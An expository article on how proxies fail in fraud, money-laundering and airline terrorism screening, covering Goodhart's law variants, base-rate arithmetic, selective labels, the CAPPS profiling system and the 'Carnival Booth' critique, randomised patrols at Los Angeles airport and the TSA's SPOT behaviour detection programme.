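# Proxy failure in fraud and terrorism screening

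## What a proxy is in screening, and how it fails

Screening means checking many people, payments or claims to find the few that involve a crime. Banks screen transfers for money laundering, airports screen passengers for attackers, and tax and benefit offices screen returns and claims for fraud. Screeners can rarely see the crime itself, so they look for things that tend to go with it, such as a ticket bought in cash or a deposit of an odd size, and they judge their own work by records such as arrests or reports filed. Anything observable that takes the place of the crime in this way is a proxy. A proxy fails when it does not reliably indicate the crime.

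### The parts of a flag

A bank customer deposits $9,500 in cash on Monday, $9,400 on Wednesday and $9,700 on Friday, and the bank's software raises an alarm. Banks in the United States must report every currency transaction over $10,000, and launderers may respond by splitting a large sum into smaller ones, a practice known as structuring or smurfing. The customer may be doing this, or she may own a bakery and be depositing its takings. *Fighting Money Laundering with Statistics and Machine Learning* (Jensen and Iosifidis, 2023) describes how a bank officer reviews such an alarm and either dismisses it or reports it to the national financial intelligence unit, the authority that receives these reports.

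The alarm is a flag, a decision to single out a person, payment or claim for further action. Screening also involves four other things that are easy to confuse. Laundering is the target behaviour, the conduct the bank runs the system to find. The size and timing of the deposits are indicators, the proxies that the system takes as inputs. The label is the recorded outcome that the bank trains its software to predict, for instance "an officer filed a report". The measure of success is whatever the bank or its regulator counts at the end of the year, perhaps the number of reports.

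The gap between label and target is the easiest to overlook. In Jensen and Iosifidis's notation, a good system estimates the probability F(x) = P(y = 1 | x) and raises an alarm when it reaches some threshold, where x is the features of a transaction and y = 1 means that the transaction should be reported for money laundering. A transaction can warrant a report without being laundering, and banks generally hear little about what happens to the reports they file. The label also changes from one study to the next, so two models could each predict their own label well and still disagree about the same customer. Among the studies Jensen and Iosifidis review, one labeled the clients of an Italian factoring firm by whether they had a connection to a money laundering trial, while another used the risk grades on file for 494 clients of a financial institution in the United States.

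### Goodhart's law and its variants

The best-known statement about proxies that stop working comes from monetary policy. In the early 1970s central banks began to steer by the money supply. Each country tended to choose the monetary aggregate (a way of counting the money in the economy) that had so far shown the steadiest relationship with national income, and hence with inflation. By 1975 many of these relationships had broken down, and the damage seemed worst for the aggregates that central banks had chosen. At a conference in Sydney that year, Charles Goodhart, an economist who served as chief adviser to the Bank of England, remarked that "any observed statistical regularity will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it", meaning pressure from someone who wants to use it for control. In his account of the episode, reposted on a central-banking blog as *Goodhart's law* (2018),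 he calls this a "humorous, throwaway line" based on only limited observation. McIntyre (2000), in a short web note, attributes the collapse to the ease with which financial institutions can devise new types of assets.

The best-known wording comes from *'Improving ratings'*, a 1997 article on audit in British universities by the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." McIntyre considers this more succinct and more general than Goodhart's original. Goodhart was describing what happens to a relationship between two quantities when an authority uses one to control the other, while Strathern was describing a measure of performance that people start to aim at. Goodhart's wording fits cash deposits just under $10,000, a regularity that banks use for control but nobody sets a target for. Strathern's fits the yearly count of reports better,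 because that count can become a target.

Strathern's sentence also drops a hedge that should stay, since Goodhart said only that regularities "tend to" collapse. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) uses a very basic model, M = G + ξ, in which the measure M equals the goal G plus a discrepancy ξ. When the discrepancy follows a normal bell curve, the effect is very small. When extreme discrepancies are much more common than extreme values of the goal, M and G become negatively correlated among the top values of M. *Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025) calls the effect benign when it is harmless, weak when further selection becomes useless, and strong when further selection does damage. For a bank, the strong case would be a risk ranking whose top hundred accounts contain fewer launderers than the next hundred, because accounts with typing errors or freak months have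 filled the top.

*Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) distinguishes four ways a proxy can fail, which often occur together. The first, regressional Goodhart, arises because a proxy is imperfect, so picking the highest scores also selects for noise. In screening, the month's most suspicious accounts will include a bakery that happened to sell its van for cash. *Embedded Agency* (2019) suggests that this variant is the easiest to deal with, because a statistician can discount the score for noise, while Manheim and Garrabrant write that it "cannot be avoided". Both are right, because the discount corrects expectations about the flagged accounts but doesn't remove the bakery from the list. For example, if the goal and the noise are independent, follow bell curves and vary equally, a score 4 points above average implies an expected goal value only 2 points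 above average.

Extremal Goodhart occurs when selection reaches cases outside the range in which anyone observed the relationship between the proxy and the target. A bank may learn from household accounts that larger cash deposits mean more risk, and then apply the rule to a supermarket. The model may be too simple for the new range, or the world may work differently there.

In causal Goodhart, the authority's own action breaks the link between the proxy and the goal. Manheim and Garrabrant's example is a planner who uses a model of wind speed to place windmills, then builds so many that they change the wind. A screening agency does something similar when it lowers the threshold for filing a report, which raises the number of reports but leaves the amount of laundering the same.

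Adversarial Goodhart involves other people with goals of their own. A launderer with $30,000 in cash makes four deposits of $7,500.

### Three routes to failure

The four variants describe how the relationship between a proxy and its target breaks down, but in screening it is often more useful to know who caused the breakdown, because the remedy depends on that.

Sometimes a proxy fails because offenders game it, changing what the system observes but not the target behaviour. *Goodhart's Law and Machine Learning* (Hennessy and Goodhart, 2023) models a statistician who fits a prediction rule to honest historical data and then applies it to people who can alter their features at a cost. Other things being equal, people have the strongest incentive to alter the features that carry the most weight in the rule, so the indicator that worked best in the historical data becomes the one most worth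 gaming. The model assumes that everyone can read the rule. Banks and border agencies usually keep theirs secret, so an offender has to learn it by trial and error, from rumour, or from the statute book where the law sets the threshold.

A proxy can also fail without anyone adapting to it, because the designers chose a label that never matched the target. *A Validity Perspective on Evaluating the Justified Use of Data-driven Decision-making Algorithms* (2022) calls this target misalignment. The outcome decision makers care about is often hard to observe, so they predict another one. In healthcare, models sometimes predict medical costs instead of health. Staff who screen child welfare reports may want to reduce both immediate danger and long-term neglect, but a model that predicts one can be a poor guide to the other. Crime screening also uses substitutes, such as arrests in place of offences.

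More data will not fix a wrong label. *Risk scores, label bias, and everything but the kitchen sink* describes a widely shared view that investigators should give an algorithm all the data they have, because useful data will help and useless data will do no harm. At best, that is true for predicting the label. If the label is "an officer filed a report", a richer dataset helps the algorithm predict whether an officer will file a report.

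The institution itself may also gain from flags and reports, whether or not they lead to criminals. Goodhart describes a similar problem in central banking. In *Goodhart's law*, he writes that authorities that have set a target often feel an incentive to show that they have met it, and may change their own behaviour, or go easy on manipulation by the firms they regulate, to claim a success. Campbell's law, which Manheim and Garrabrant quote, is the related claim that the more weight a social indicator carries in decisions, the more pressure there is to corrupt it. They also retell the story, which may not be true (they say "supposedly"), that the British authorities in colonial India offered a reward for dead cobras and people responded by breeding cobras. A fraud team whose budget depends on its number of flags has much the same incentive as the breeders.

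Proxy failure is different from ordinary prediction error, which occurs because any judgement from imperfect signs will get some cases wrong. If the label is right, the people being screened do not react and the staff have no stake in the answer, the error rate in a fair test will be close to the error rate in use, at least until conditions change. Better data or a better model can then reduce the error. Regressional Goodhart is little more than this kind of error among the highest-ranked cases.

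Gaming adds a bias that was absent when the rule was tested. In Hennessy and Goodhart's algebra, the prediction for a person who games the rule equals the prediction the statistician believes she is making plus an extra term, which they call Goodhart bias. *The path toward equal performance in medical machine learning* draws a similar distinction for labels. Random label noise can mean that a model needs more data to perform as well, while label bias means that the records err systematically, as when doctors underdiagnose a disease in one group of patients. In screening, an officer who occasionally ticks the wrong box adds noise, while one who reports every customer from one country adds bias that a model trained on his files will reproduce.

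### The arithmetic of rare crimes

Even a proxy in good working order produces mostly wrong flags when the crime is rare. Suppose that an agency screens 1,000,000 people, of whom 100 are offenders. This share, 1 in 10,000, is the base rate. The system flags 90% of the offenders and only 1% of the innocent:

- 90% of 100 offenders gives 90 correct flags and leaves 10 false negatives, guilty people whom the system does not flag.
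- 1% of 999,900 innocent people gives 9,999 false positives, innocent people whom it does flag.

The agency has now flagged 10,089 people, of whom 90 are offenders. Precision, the share of flags that are correct, is 90 / 10,089, or about 0.9% (one in 112).

Overall accuracy hides this. The system reaches the right decision on about 99.0% of the million people, but a system that flagged nobody would be right about 99.99% of them. To make half of its flags correct while still catching 90 offenders, the agency would have to cut its false positives to 90, or one in every 11,110 innocent people.

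Real figures can be similar. Jensen and Iosifidis, citing earlier work, state that over 98% of money-laundering alarms can be false positives. We can't infer much about the average bank from this figure, but the arithmetic makes such a high rate unsurprising.

A system with a precision of 0.9% can still be useful, because a flagged person is about 89 times as likely to be an offender as a person picked at random. Whether that precision is acceptable depends on what happens to people after they are flagged. If a flag leads only to a clerk's second look at a payment, the agency may well think it reasonable to make 112 checks to find one criminal. If a flag leads to a frozen account or an arrest, the agency does this to 111 innocent people for every offender.

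Now suppose the offenders learn the indicator. Most of them change how they book, pay or travel, so detection falls from 90% to 30%, while innocent people have no reason to change anything.

| | Before gaming | After gaming |
|---|---|---|
| Offenders flagged | 90 | 30 |
| Offenders missed | 10 | 70 |
| Innocent people flagged | 9,999 | 9,999 |
| All flags | 10,089 | 10,029 |
| Precision | about 0.9% | about 0.3% |

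The system now catches two thirds fewer offenders, but the number of flags has fallen by only 0.6%, so staff are as busy as before. The burden on innocent people is unchanged. The agency could lower its threshold to catch all 90 offenders again, but if that meant flagging 5% of innocent people, there would be 49,995 false positives and precision would fall below 0.2%.

### Why the operator may not notice

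No real agency can fill in the table's row for missed offenders from its own files. It investigates the people it flags and, at best, learns the truth about them, but it learns nothing about everybody else. Statisticians call this problem selective labels, meaning that outcomes are known only for the cases that the system or its staff chose to examine. The name comes from a 2017 paper by Lakkaraju and colleagues, *The Selective Labels Problem*, whose example is bail. A court finds out whether a defendant would fail to return for trial only if the judge releases him. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) finds the problem pervasive well beyond criminal justice, especially where earlier decisions screened people in or out. Medical researchers have known a closely related problem for decades as verification bias. It arises when only certain patients receive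 the definitive test, as *Target Recoverability under Selective Labels* (2026) explains.

In the worked example, the agency's files contain 90 known offenders before the gaming and 30 after it. The system flagged every known offender in both cases, so an analyst who computed the detection rate from the files would get 100% both times. *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions* (D'Amour, 2025) describes this difficulty, in which the evaluation data come from the same decision system that the evaluators want to improve.

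The problem gets worse if the agency retrains its software on these files and counts everyone it never examined as innocent. The 70 offenders who slipped through then become examples of innocent behaviour, and the software comes to rate the gamed pattern as safe. Researchers sometimes have to treat unexamined cases this way. Jensen and Iosifidis describe a study of 335 suppliers to a company on trial for money laundering. Investigators had labelled 23 of them as colluders, and the study treated the other 312, whom nobody had investigated, as honest. Its designers knew the risk and hoped that any hidden colluders would show up as apparent mistakes by the model. In another study, on false invoices in Chile, only 1,692 of 582,161 firms (about 0.3%) had a label.

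Statisticians can correct for a non-random sample by reweighting it, which means giving more weight to examined cases that resemble the unexamined ones. This can fail if the person who chose the cases acted on information missing from the file. *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) gives the example of a judge who sees more than the recorded data. Reweighting also requires that every kind of case had some chance of being examined. If a bank never flags a certain kind of customer, it has no examined cases of that kind to reweight. De-Arteaga, Dubrawski and Chouldechova (2018), in *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency*, argue that the standard corrections often fail even when the file contains everything the decision maker knew.

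Drift is a change over time in how well a proxy tracks the target behaviour, whether or not anyone intends it. Gaming is one cause, but an indicator can also drift when offenders do nothing new. If most travellers stop using cash, a cash ticket becomes a rarer sign and perhaps a stronger one. If a bank opens branches in a district full of market traders, large cash deposits become a weaker sign. A test on stored data cannot reveal these changes, so a system rechecked every year against the same old cases will keep scoring 90%. *Why machines will still not rule the world* (2026) points out that a high score on a fixed benchmark shows that a model fits the distribution the test cases came from, but cannot show that it will do well once that distribution shifts. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* adds that a deployed algorithm can itself change its surroundings, which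 such tests also miss.

Only the number of offenders caught changes, falling from 90 to 30, and deterrence could also explain that drop. If screening had scared most offenders away and only about 33 remained, a system that still caught 90% of them would also catch 30, and the agency could report that deterrence had worked. To tell deterrence from evasion, the agency has to examine people the system did not flag, for instance through a random audit, which fully checks cases picked by chance. This is expensive when the crime is so rare. With 70 missed offenders among 989,971 unflagged people, an audit of 10,000 of them would on average find fewer than one.

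## Airline passenger profiling and the case for random searches

In the late 1990s, American airlines began using a computer program to choose which passengers to screen more closely. Early accounts call it CAPS (Computer Assisted Passenger Screening), and later ones call it CAPPS, with "Prescreening" in the name. The program scored passengers on information the airlines already had, such as how they had bought their tickets. The case is unusually well documented because the commission that investigated the attacks of 11 September 2001 traced what happened to the 19 hijackers at check-in.

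### What the program scored

In 1997 a presidential commission under Vice President Al Gore argued that information already in computer databases could be used to separate the great majority of passengers, who pose little or no risk, from a small minority who merit attention. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulated airline security, required airlines to adopt an approved profiling program in 1998 and kept the scoring rules secret.

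*Carnival Booth* (Chakrabarti and Strauss, 2002), a university course paper, describes the program from the outside, using news reports, interviews with airport staff, leaks in the congressional record and prototypes by software firms bidding to build later versions. According to the paper, the program compared each passenger's ticket purchases with a profile of past terrorists and produced a "threat index". It then flagged the passengers with the highest index on each flight, between 3% and 8% of the total. Chakrabarti and Strauss were guessing when they suggested that the profile might have given weight to one-way tickets bought in cash by people who often travelled abroad, and that a neural network (a program that learns patterns from examples) did the scoring.

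The program also flagged a few passengers at random. The Gore Commission had asked for this to keep the system from singling out any one group, not because it expected random searches to catch attackers.

About 639 million passengers a year passed through American airports at the time. Flagging 3–8% of them would produce roughly 19 to 51 million flags a year, almost all on innocent people. With so many false positives, the program's value depended on what happened after a passenger was flagged.

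### Ten flagged hijackers

Being flagged for extra scrutiny on 11 September placed little burden on innocent passengers, but it did nothing to stop an attacker. The 9/11 Commission's *Notes* report that ten of the 19 hijackers were selected. The table combines the flight-by-flight account of the 9/11 Commission (2004) with details of the hijackers' luggage from *The Aviation Security System and the 9/11 Attacks*, a statement by the Commission's staff.

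| Flight | Hijackers | Flagged | What the flag led to |
|---|---|---|---|
| American 11 | 5 | 4 | Explosives scan of two men's bags; one man's bags held until he boarded; one man had no checked bags |
| United 175 | 5 | 0 | Nothing |
| American 77 | 5 | 5 | Two men's bags held until they boarded; three men had no checked bags |
| United 93 | 4 | 1 | Explosives scan of one bag |

The profile identified at most seven of the ten hijackers selected for screening. A check-in agent chose two brothers on American 77 himself, because one had no photo identification and could not understand English, and because both seemed suspicious. Mohamed Atta, who led the attacks, was apparently selected at random. Seven out of 19 is 37%, far above the 3–8% of ordinary passengers whom the program flagged. The figure is rough because there were only 19 hijackers, but it suggests that the indicators were of some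 use in identifying dangerous passengers.

The flags did not stop the September 11 hijackers, because a flag affected only a passenger's checked luggage. The airline either scanned the bags for explosives or held them off the plane until their owner had boarded. According to the Commission's *Staff Report* (2004), the second procedure was meant to stop a bomber who checks a bag and then leaves the airport. It could not stop a man who intended to die on the plane, because he would board anyway. Four of the flagged hijackers had checked no bags, so the flag had no effect on them.

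The FAA designed the response this way because nobody had hijacked a domestic flight for a decade and explosives had historically killed far more people than hijackings. The 9/11 Commission's *Counterterrorism Evolves* (2004) adds that flagged passengers had to undergo extra checks of their carry-on bags until 1997, when the system moved to computers. The FAA dropped those checks mainly because it worried about discrimination and checkpoint delays. Its officials also believed that ordinary checkpoint screening was working.

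Closer searches might not have stopped the hijackers either. Two of the men on American 77 set off both metal detectors, and a screener passed them after checking them with a hand-held wand. An expert who reviewed the video for the Commission called the screener's work "marginal at best". The airlines' rules also allowed knives with blades under four inches, and screeners who found a small knife usually gave it back.

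The program predicted its target about as well as anyone could have hoped from ticket data. The failure was in how the airlines responded to its predictions, because the designers had planned that response for one kind of attacker, a bomber who wants to survive.

### Testing the system on harmless flights

After the attacks, the FAA applied the flag to the passenger as well as the luggage. A flagged passenger might now have to open her carry-on bags, answer questions, stand in a separate line or submit to a body search. This fixed the flaw the hijackers had exploited, but it also let passengers tell whether the program had flagged them.

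Chakrabarti and Strauss built their argument on this. A terrorist group doesn't need to know the secret profile, because it can find out how the profile treats each of its members:

1. The group sends a member on an ordinary flight, with no weapon and no plan to do harm, and he notes whether he receives extra scrutiny.
2. If he does, the group sends someone else.
3. It repeats this until it finds a member who consistently gets through without a flag.
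4. It sends that member on the real attack.

The method is called Carnival Booth, after the fairground barker who invites people to step up and see whether they are winners. The test flights carry almost no risk, because the police have no reason to arrest a man who is carrying nothing illegal and is not wanted for anything.

Suppose that an airport has enough staff to search 8% of its passengers thoroughly. If it picks them all at random, every attacker faces an 8% risk of a thorough search, and test flights can't lower that risk. Now suppose that the airport picks 6% of passengers by profile and another 2% at random from the remaining 94%. An attacker who knows from test flights that the profile doesn't flag him faces a risk of 2/94, or about 2.1%, which is almost three quarters lower than under fully random selection.

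The profile still does better against attackers who have not tested it. If it flags half of them, their risk of a thorough search is about 51%, more than six times their risk under random selection. The two systems work equally well when an attacker has a 6% chance of being flagged by the profile, the same as an average passenger. So the profile works better than random selection if attackers look even slightly more suspicious than the average passenger, but worse if they can choose someone who looks less suspicious.

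A thorough search is not the same as an arrest, however. Chakrabarti and Strauss assumed, arbitrarily as they say, that a thorough search finds an attacker's weapon 75% of the time and the standard checkpoint 25% of the time. Under random selection the chance of catching him is then

0.75 × 0.08 + 0.25 × 0.92 = 29%.

Under the profile, against an attacker who is certain not to match it, the chance is

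0.75 × 0.02 + 0.25 × 0.98 = 26%.

They describe the gap as four percentage points, but by their own figures it is three. The effect is much smaller than the fall from 8% to 2.1% suggests. Under random selection, the standard checkpoint accounts for 23 of the 29 percentage points in the chance of an arrest, and the group's test flights do not weaken it. When they raised the standard checkpoint's success rate from 25% to 40%, the chance of an arrest under random selection rose to 42.8%.

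### How many test flights a group would need

A member who isn't flagged on one flight may be flagged on the next, because the program ranks passengers against the others on the same flight, and the others change. Chakrabarti and Strauss therefore simulated the process. They gave terrorists higher scores on average than the public, since a profile would otherwise be pointless, and assumed that both sets of scores followed a bell curve. The terrorists averaged 50 out of 100 and the public 30 in a moderately good profile, compared with 70 and 20 in a highly tuned one. The standard deviation, a measure of spread, was 20 in each case. They simulated 7,000 attacks for every combination of profile and number of test flights, with 75 other passengers on each flight.

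After four flights without a flag, the profile caught fewer attackers than random selection did. After six, it added nothing. The quality of the profile made little difference to these numbers, a finding the paper calls a "striking result".

The simulation counts the clean flights that the chosen member needs, not the recruits the group goes through to find him, which helps explain the result. The number of recruits depends heavily on the quality of the profile. By a rough calculation, the highly tuned profile would flag about 83% of terrorists if the cut-off were set to flag the top 6% of the public. A group of five would then have about a 39% chance (0.83 to the fifth power) that every member is flagged. The simulation avoids this problem by letting the group keep recruiting until someone passes.

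Chakrabarti and Strauss defend the assumption by pointing to how varied known terrorists are. Their examples include John Walker Lindh, a young white Californian who fought for the Taliban, and Richard Reid, a British citizen who tried to blow up a plane with explosives in his shoes. These examples show that terrorists as a whole are diverse, but not that any one cell can recruit such a range of people.

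There is better evidence that attackers make test flights. *Carnival Booth* cites press reports that Atta and others took the flights they later hijacked in the weeks before the attacks, and the 9/11 Commission's staff found that al-Qaeda agents flew within the United States to observe security. Neither account shows that the group used these flights to find out which members would be flagged. The airlines flagged nine of the ten hijackers on the two American Airlines flights, which suggests that it didn't. However, if the group had learned that being flagged had little effect, it would have had no reason to avoid using flagged members.

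### When testing the system backfires

Four years later, Martonosi and Barnett (2006), in *How Effective Is Security Screening of Airline Passengers?*, set out a model that covers both the supporters of profiling and its critics. It has five main quantities:

- C is the chance that the profile flags a real terrorist.
- r is the share of unflagged passengers whom the airport picks at random.
- p₁ is the chance that the basic search finds the weapon.
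- p₂ is the chance that the thorough search finds it.
- T is the lowest chance of success at which the group would still go ahead, which they call the deterrence threshold.

An attacker who tries to board succeeds with probability

(1 − C)(1 − r)(1 − p₁) + [C + (1 − C)r](1 − p₂).

The first part covers attackers who get only the basic search, and the second covers those who get the thorough one.

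Supporters of profiling tend to assume that C is close to 1, but Martonosi and Barnett see little ground for this. An earlier study had estimated C at between 90% and 96%, while according to press reports available in 2006, the program had flagged only six of the 19 hijackers, or 32%. Supporters also say little about p₂. In undercover tests at 15 airports in 2003, screeners repeatedly failed to find weapons and explosives, and metal detectors cannot find plastic explosives. If the thorough search is no better than the basic one, it makes no difference which passengers receive it.

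The critics assume instead that the supply of recruits is unlimited and that each recruit's chance of being flagged is independent of the others', as if the intelligence services could never connect two members of the same group. They also assume that the group will attack regardless of what it learns from its test flights. Martonosi and Barnett challenge this last assumption with the example of a lone attacker who correctly believes that the basic search would stop him 20% of the time and the thorough search 85% of the time. The profile has a 60% chance of flagging him, the airport selects no one at random, and he will not attack unless his chance of success is at least 25%.

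If the attacker makes no test flight, his chance of success is 0.6 × 15% + 0.4 × 80% = 41%, so he attacks. If he makes one, there is a 60% chance he learns that the profile flags him. His chance of success would then be only 15%, so he gives up. There is a 40% chance he learns that the profile doesn't flag him, in which case he attacks with an 80% chance of success. His overall chance of success with a test flight is therefore 0.4 × 80% = 32%. The test flight makes a successful attack less likely because it can deter him from an attack that might have worked.

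This is a good reply to the claim that test flights always help the attacker, but it depends heavily on his acting alone. If he has one partner, whom the profile flags or clears independently, and the other numbers stay the same, the chance that at least one of them is clear is 1 − 0.6² = 64%. The pair then succeed 64% × 80% = 51% of the time, which is better than the 41% they would have had without a test flight. With three members, the chance of success is 63%. If the profile instead flags all the members or none of them, because the authorities know they are connected, the chance stays at 32% however large the group is. Martonosi and Barnett note that similar examples are possible with several terrorists, though with these numbers the members' scores would have to be linked.

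The example also works only if a 15% chance of success would deter the attacker. An attacker who would accept those odds will attack whether or not he is flagged, so a test flight makes no difference if he is acting alone. Martonosi and Barnett think that most groups fear an embarrassing failure and have easier targets on the ground, so T may be fairly high. They concede that T is the hardest quantity to estimate, because terrorists can't be surveyed, and that a group deterred from attacking a plane may attack something else.

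### Why the basic search matters most

When few passengers are picked at random, the chance of stopping an attacker at the airport is approximately

Q ≈ p₁ + C(p₂ − p₁).

Everyone gets the basic search, and the thorough search raises the chance of detection only for attackers whom the profile flags. Martonosi and Barnett use what they call "mildly educated" guesses: the profile flags 50% of attackers (C), the basic search detects 20% of the attackers who get only that search (p₁), and the thorough search detects 50% of those who get it (p₂). The overall chance of detecting an attacker (Q) is then 35%.

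The airport could raise Q to 40% by improving the basic search by 5 percentage points, provided that the thorough search, which includes the basic one, improves by as much. Improving the thorough search alone would take 10 points, and improving the profile alone would mean raising C by almost 17 points. A given improvement therefore raises Q most when it is made to the basic search, although the model doesn't compare the costs of these improvements.

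Deterrence can increase the benefit of better screening. Suppose a group will attempt an attack only if its chance of success exceeds a threshold T, which is equally likely to lie anywhere between 25% and 75%. If the chance of success is 65%, four groups in five will try, and the overall chance of a successful attack is 0.8 × 0.65 = 52%. If screening lowers the chance of success to 60%, seven in ten will try, and the overall chance falls to 0.7 × 0.60 = 42%. The overall chance therefore falls by 10 percentage points, although an attacker's chance of success fell by only 5.

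Chakrabarti and Strauss also wanted to spend the money on the search that everyone undergoes, partly because a terrorist group can't test it safely. To find out whether a checkpoint detects a bomb, the group has to bring one, and if the checkpoint works, the group loses a member. They added that if the government kept profiling, it should do so out of passengers' sight. Staff could send a flagged passenger's suitcase through a better scanner below the concourse without his knowing.

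### The square-root rule

Purely random selection is safe from test flights, but it wastes the information in the profile. William Press, a computational scientist, worked out a compromise in *Strong Profiling Is Not Mathematically Optimal for Discovering Rare Malfeasors* (2009). He considers a slightly different problem from the airport's, in which one person in a population is an offender. The screeners have a correct estimate of how likely each person is to be the offender, and they keep picking people to check until they find him. They keep no record of whom they have cleared, so they may check the same innocent person many times.

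If person i is the offender with probability pᵢ, and the screeners pick him with probability qᵢ at each draw, they will need 1/qᵢ draws on average to reach him. The expected number of checks is therefore the sum of pᵢ/qᵢ over everyone. This sum is smallest when each qᵢ is proportional to the square root of pᵢ. Someone who is 100 times as likely as another passenger to be the offender should therefore be checked 10 times as often.

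If there is one offender among 10 high-risk people and 1,000 low-risk people, and each high-risk person is 100 times as likely to be the offender as each low-risk person, then the offender is equally likely to be in either group.

| How screeners choose | Average checks if he is high-risk | Average checks if he is low-risk | Overall average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone equally | 1,010 | 1,010 | 1,010 |
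| In proportion to risk | 20 | 2,000 | 1,010 |
| In proportion to the square root of risk | 110 | 1,100 | 605 |

Checking people in proportion to their risk is no better on average than ignoring risk. Half of all checks go to the same ten people, at least nine of whom are innocent, and it takes a very long time to reach anyone else. Under the square-root rule, about 9% of checks go to those ten people.

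Press's square-root rule assumes that the risk estimates are right, so it is not in itself a defence against gaming, but it still helps. The middle column shows that if the offender can make himself look low-risk, selection in proportion to risk takes almost twice as long to find him as equal selection, while the square-root rule takes only 9% longer.

The rule also shows roughly how lopsided the 6% and 2% split is. If the profile flags 37% of attackers, as it may have done in 2001, and 6% of everyone else, a flagged passenger is about nine times as likely to be an attacker as an unflagged one. The square root of nine is three, so the airport should search flagged passengers at about three times the rate of unflagged ones. If it can search 8% of all passengers, it would search about 22% of those who match the profile and about 7% of those who don't. An attacker known to be unflagged would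 then face a 7% risk of being searched instead of 2.1%.

The drawback of a softer rule, which does not always search the passengers with the highest scores first, is that most passengers who match the profile escape a thorough search. Searching the highest scores first would more often catch an attacker who flies only once and has made no test flight. The case for the softer rule depends on the same people being screened repeatedly, whether they are innocent travellers or attackers testing the system. Random searches can also serve as random audits, a method that tax authorities use.

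### Random patrols at Los Angeles airport

Security staff face the same choice when they decide where to stand. Police at Los Angeles International Airport had too few officers to cover every road into the airport and too few dog teams to cover every terminal. Anyone who watched long enough could learn a regular timetable. In 2007 the police began using ARMOR, a University of Southern California program that randomises the schedules of road checkpoints and dog patrols (Pita, Jain, Marecki and colleagues, *Deployed ARMOR Protection*, 2008).

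The program treats the problem as a Stackelberg game, in which the police move first. They commit to a set of probabilities, and the attacker observes these for as long as he likes, then picks the target that suits him best. A simple version has one dog team and two terminals, A and B. A successful attack would do 2 units of harm at A and 1 at B, and the dog team always prevents an attack at the terminal where it is present.

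If the team always guards terminal A, the attacker goes to terminal B and the loss is 1. If the team tosses a coin each day, he prefers A, where he has an even chance of causing a loss of 2, so the expected loss is again 1. The best schedule puts the team at A two thirds of the time. The expected loss is then 2/3 at either terminal (2 × 1/3 at A and 1 × 2/3 at B), so the attacker gains nothing by choosing between them. Even if he knows the schedule's exact probabilities, he can't know where the dogs will be tomorrow. Test flights were useful against CAPPS because a person it cleared last week would probably be cleared again.

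It is much harder to establish whether the patrols worked. Most of the published evidence comes from ARMOR's developers and consists of favourable opinions from the police, reports of weapons found at checkpoints, and simulations in which ARMOR's schedules did better than uniformly random ones. The simulations assume the same model of the attacker that the program uses. The weapons show that officers were searching cars, but not that they would have found fewer on a different schedule. Attacks on any one airport are too rare for a comparison of the numbers before and after 2007 to settle the question. The stronger argument for the schedules is the logical one that if nobody can predict the timetable, an attacker has one less thing to learn by watching.

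### Prescreening today

The government first planned to replace CAPPS with a system called CAPPS II, but later dropped that plan in favor of Secure Flight. The Transportation Security Administration (TSA), which took over airport security after the attacks, had hoped to introduce Secure Flight by 2005, but Martonosi and Barnett report that it was still not in place in February 2006. The TSA finished taking over the checks from the airlines in 2010.

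Secure Flight chooses passengers for extra screening in three ways. It compares each passenger's name, date of birth and sex with government watch lists, and a match can lead to a more thorough search or a ban from flying. Rules based on intelligence and travel data can select passengers who are on no list. The TSA also picks some people at random, including members of PreCheck, its programme of lighter screening for travellers who have passed a background check. The TSA does not publish the share it picks at random, so outsiders cannot calculate the current equivalent of the 2.1%. The rules have also changed over time. In June 2025 the Department of Homeland Security announced the end of Quiet Skies, a programme that had used travel patterns to choose passengers for extra searches and observation by air marshals.

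The weakness that Chakrabarti and Strauss identified remains, at least in part. Passengers chosen for the thorough search usually find the letters SSSS on their boarding pass, so they may learn that they were flagged before they reach the checkpoint. Random selection makes one marked pass harder to interpret, because it could be due to chance, but a long run of unmarked passes still suggests that the profile does not flag the passenger.

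People can game a watch list in a different way, by travelling under names that the authorities don't know. In December 1999 Ahmed Ressam, who planned to bomb Los Angeles airport, took a ferry from Canada to the United States with explosives in his car. He gave his name as Benni Noris, and a background check on that name found nothing. A customs inspector, Diana Dean, had his car searched on arrival because he seemed nervous. The TSA later trained behaviour detection officers to look for signs of this kind.

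## Airport behaviour detection judged by arrests

In 2003 the TSA began training airport screeners to look for signs of stress, fear and deception in passengers, under a programme called SPOT (Screening of Passengers by Observation Techniques). Unlike CAPS, which had scored ticket data by computer, SPOT had officers score people by eye as they queued. By 2012 the programme had about 3,000 officers at 176 airports and had cost about $900 million since 2007. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress, reviewed it in *Aviation Security* (2010) and again in *Aviation Security* (2013).

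### How officers scored passengers

SPOT officers learned a secret list of signs, each worth a set number of points, in four days of classes and three days of practice at an airport. The list eventually covered 94 signs. Officers worked in pairs and had about 30 seconds to assess each passenger:

1. They added up in their heads the points for any signs that stood out from normal behaviour at that checkpoint.
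2. If both officers agreed that the total had passed a threshold, they sent the passenger to referral screening. There, staff searched the passenger and his bags while the officers made casual conversation and kept scoring. This took 13 minutes on average.
3. If the total passed a second threshold, or if they found something such as a false passport, they called the police. The police could question the passenger, check his record, arrest him or let him go.

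The two officers had to agree that the total was high enough, but they did not have to have seen the same signs.

The TSA set the points by professional judgement, and GAO found that the TSA deployed SPOT nationwide without first testing whether the scores worked. TSA officials said they had to act quickly against threats that other checks might miss. Paul Ekman, a psychologist whose research on facial expressions the TSA cited in support of SPOT, told GAO that nobody had done credible research on whether the scores would work in an airport. David Givens, another expert the TSA cited, thought most people would struggle to look for more than nine signs.

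Officers also applied the list very differently. GAO found that in fiscal years 2011 and 2012, individual officers made from 0 to 26 referrals per 160 hours of work. Of the 25 officers GAO interviewed, 21 said that officers could interpret some of the signs differently. Some of the variation may also reflect differences between airports and their passengers, as the TSA argued.

### Stress as a sign of hostile intent

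According to the TSA's strategic plan, behaviour detection "must be dedicated to finding individuals with the intent to do harm". Officers can't see intent, so SPOT used stress in its place. For this to work, a passenger's fidgeting has to reflect stress, the stress has to come from hiding something, and what he is hiding has to be a planned attack. But a passenger may be stressed because he is afraid of flying, or he may be hiding drugs rather than a planned attack.

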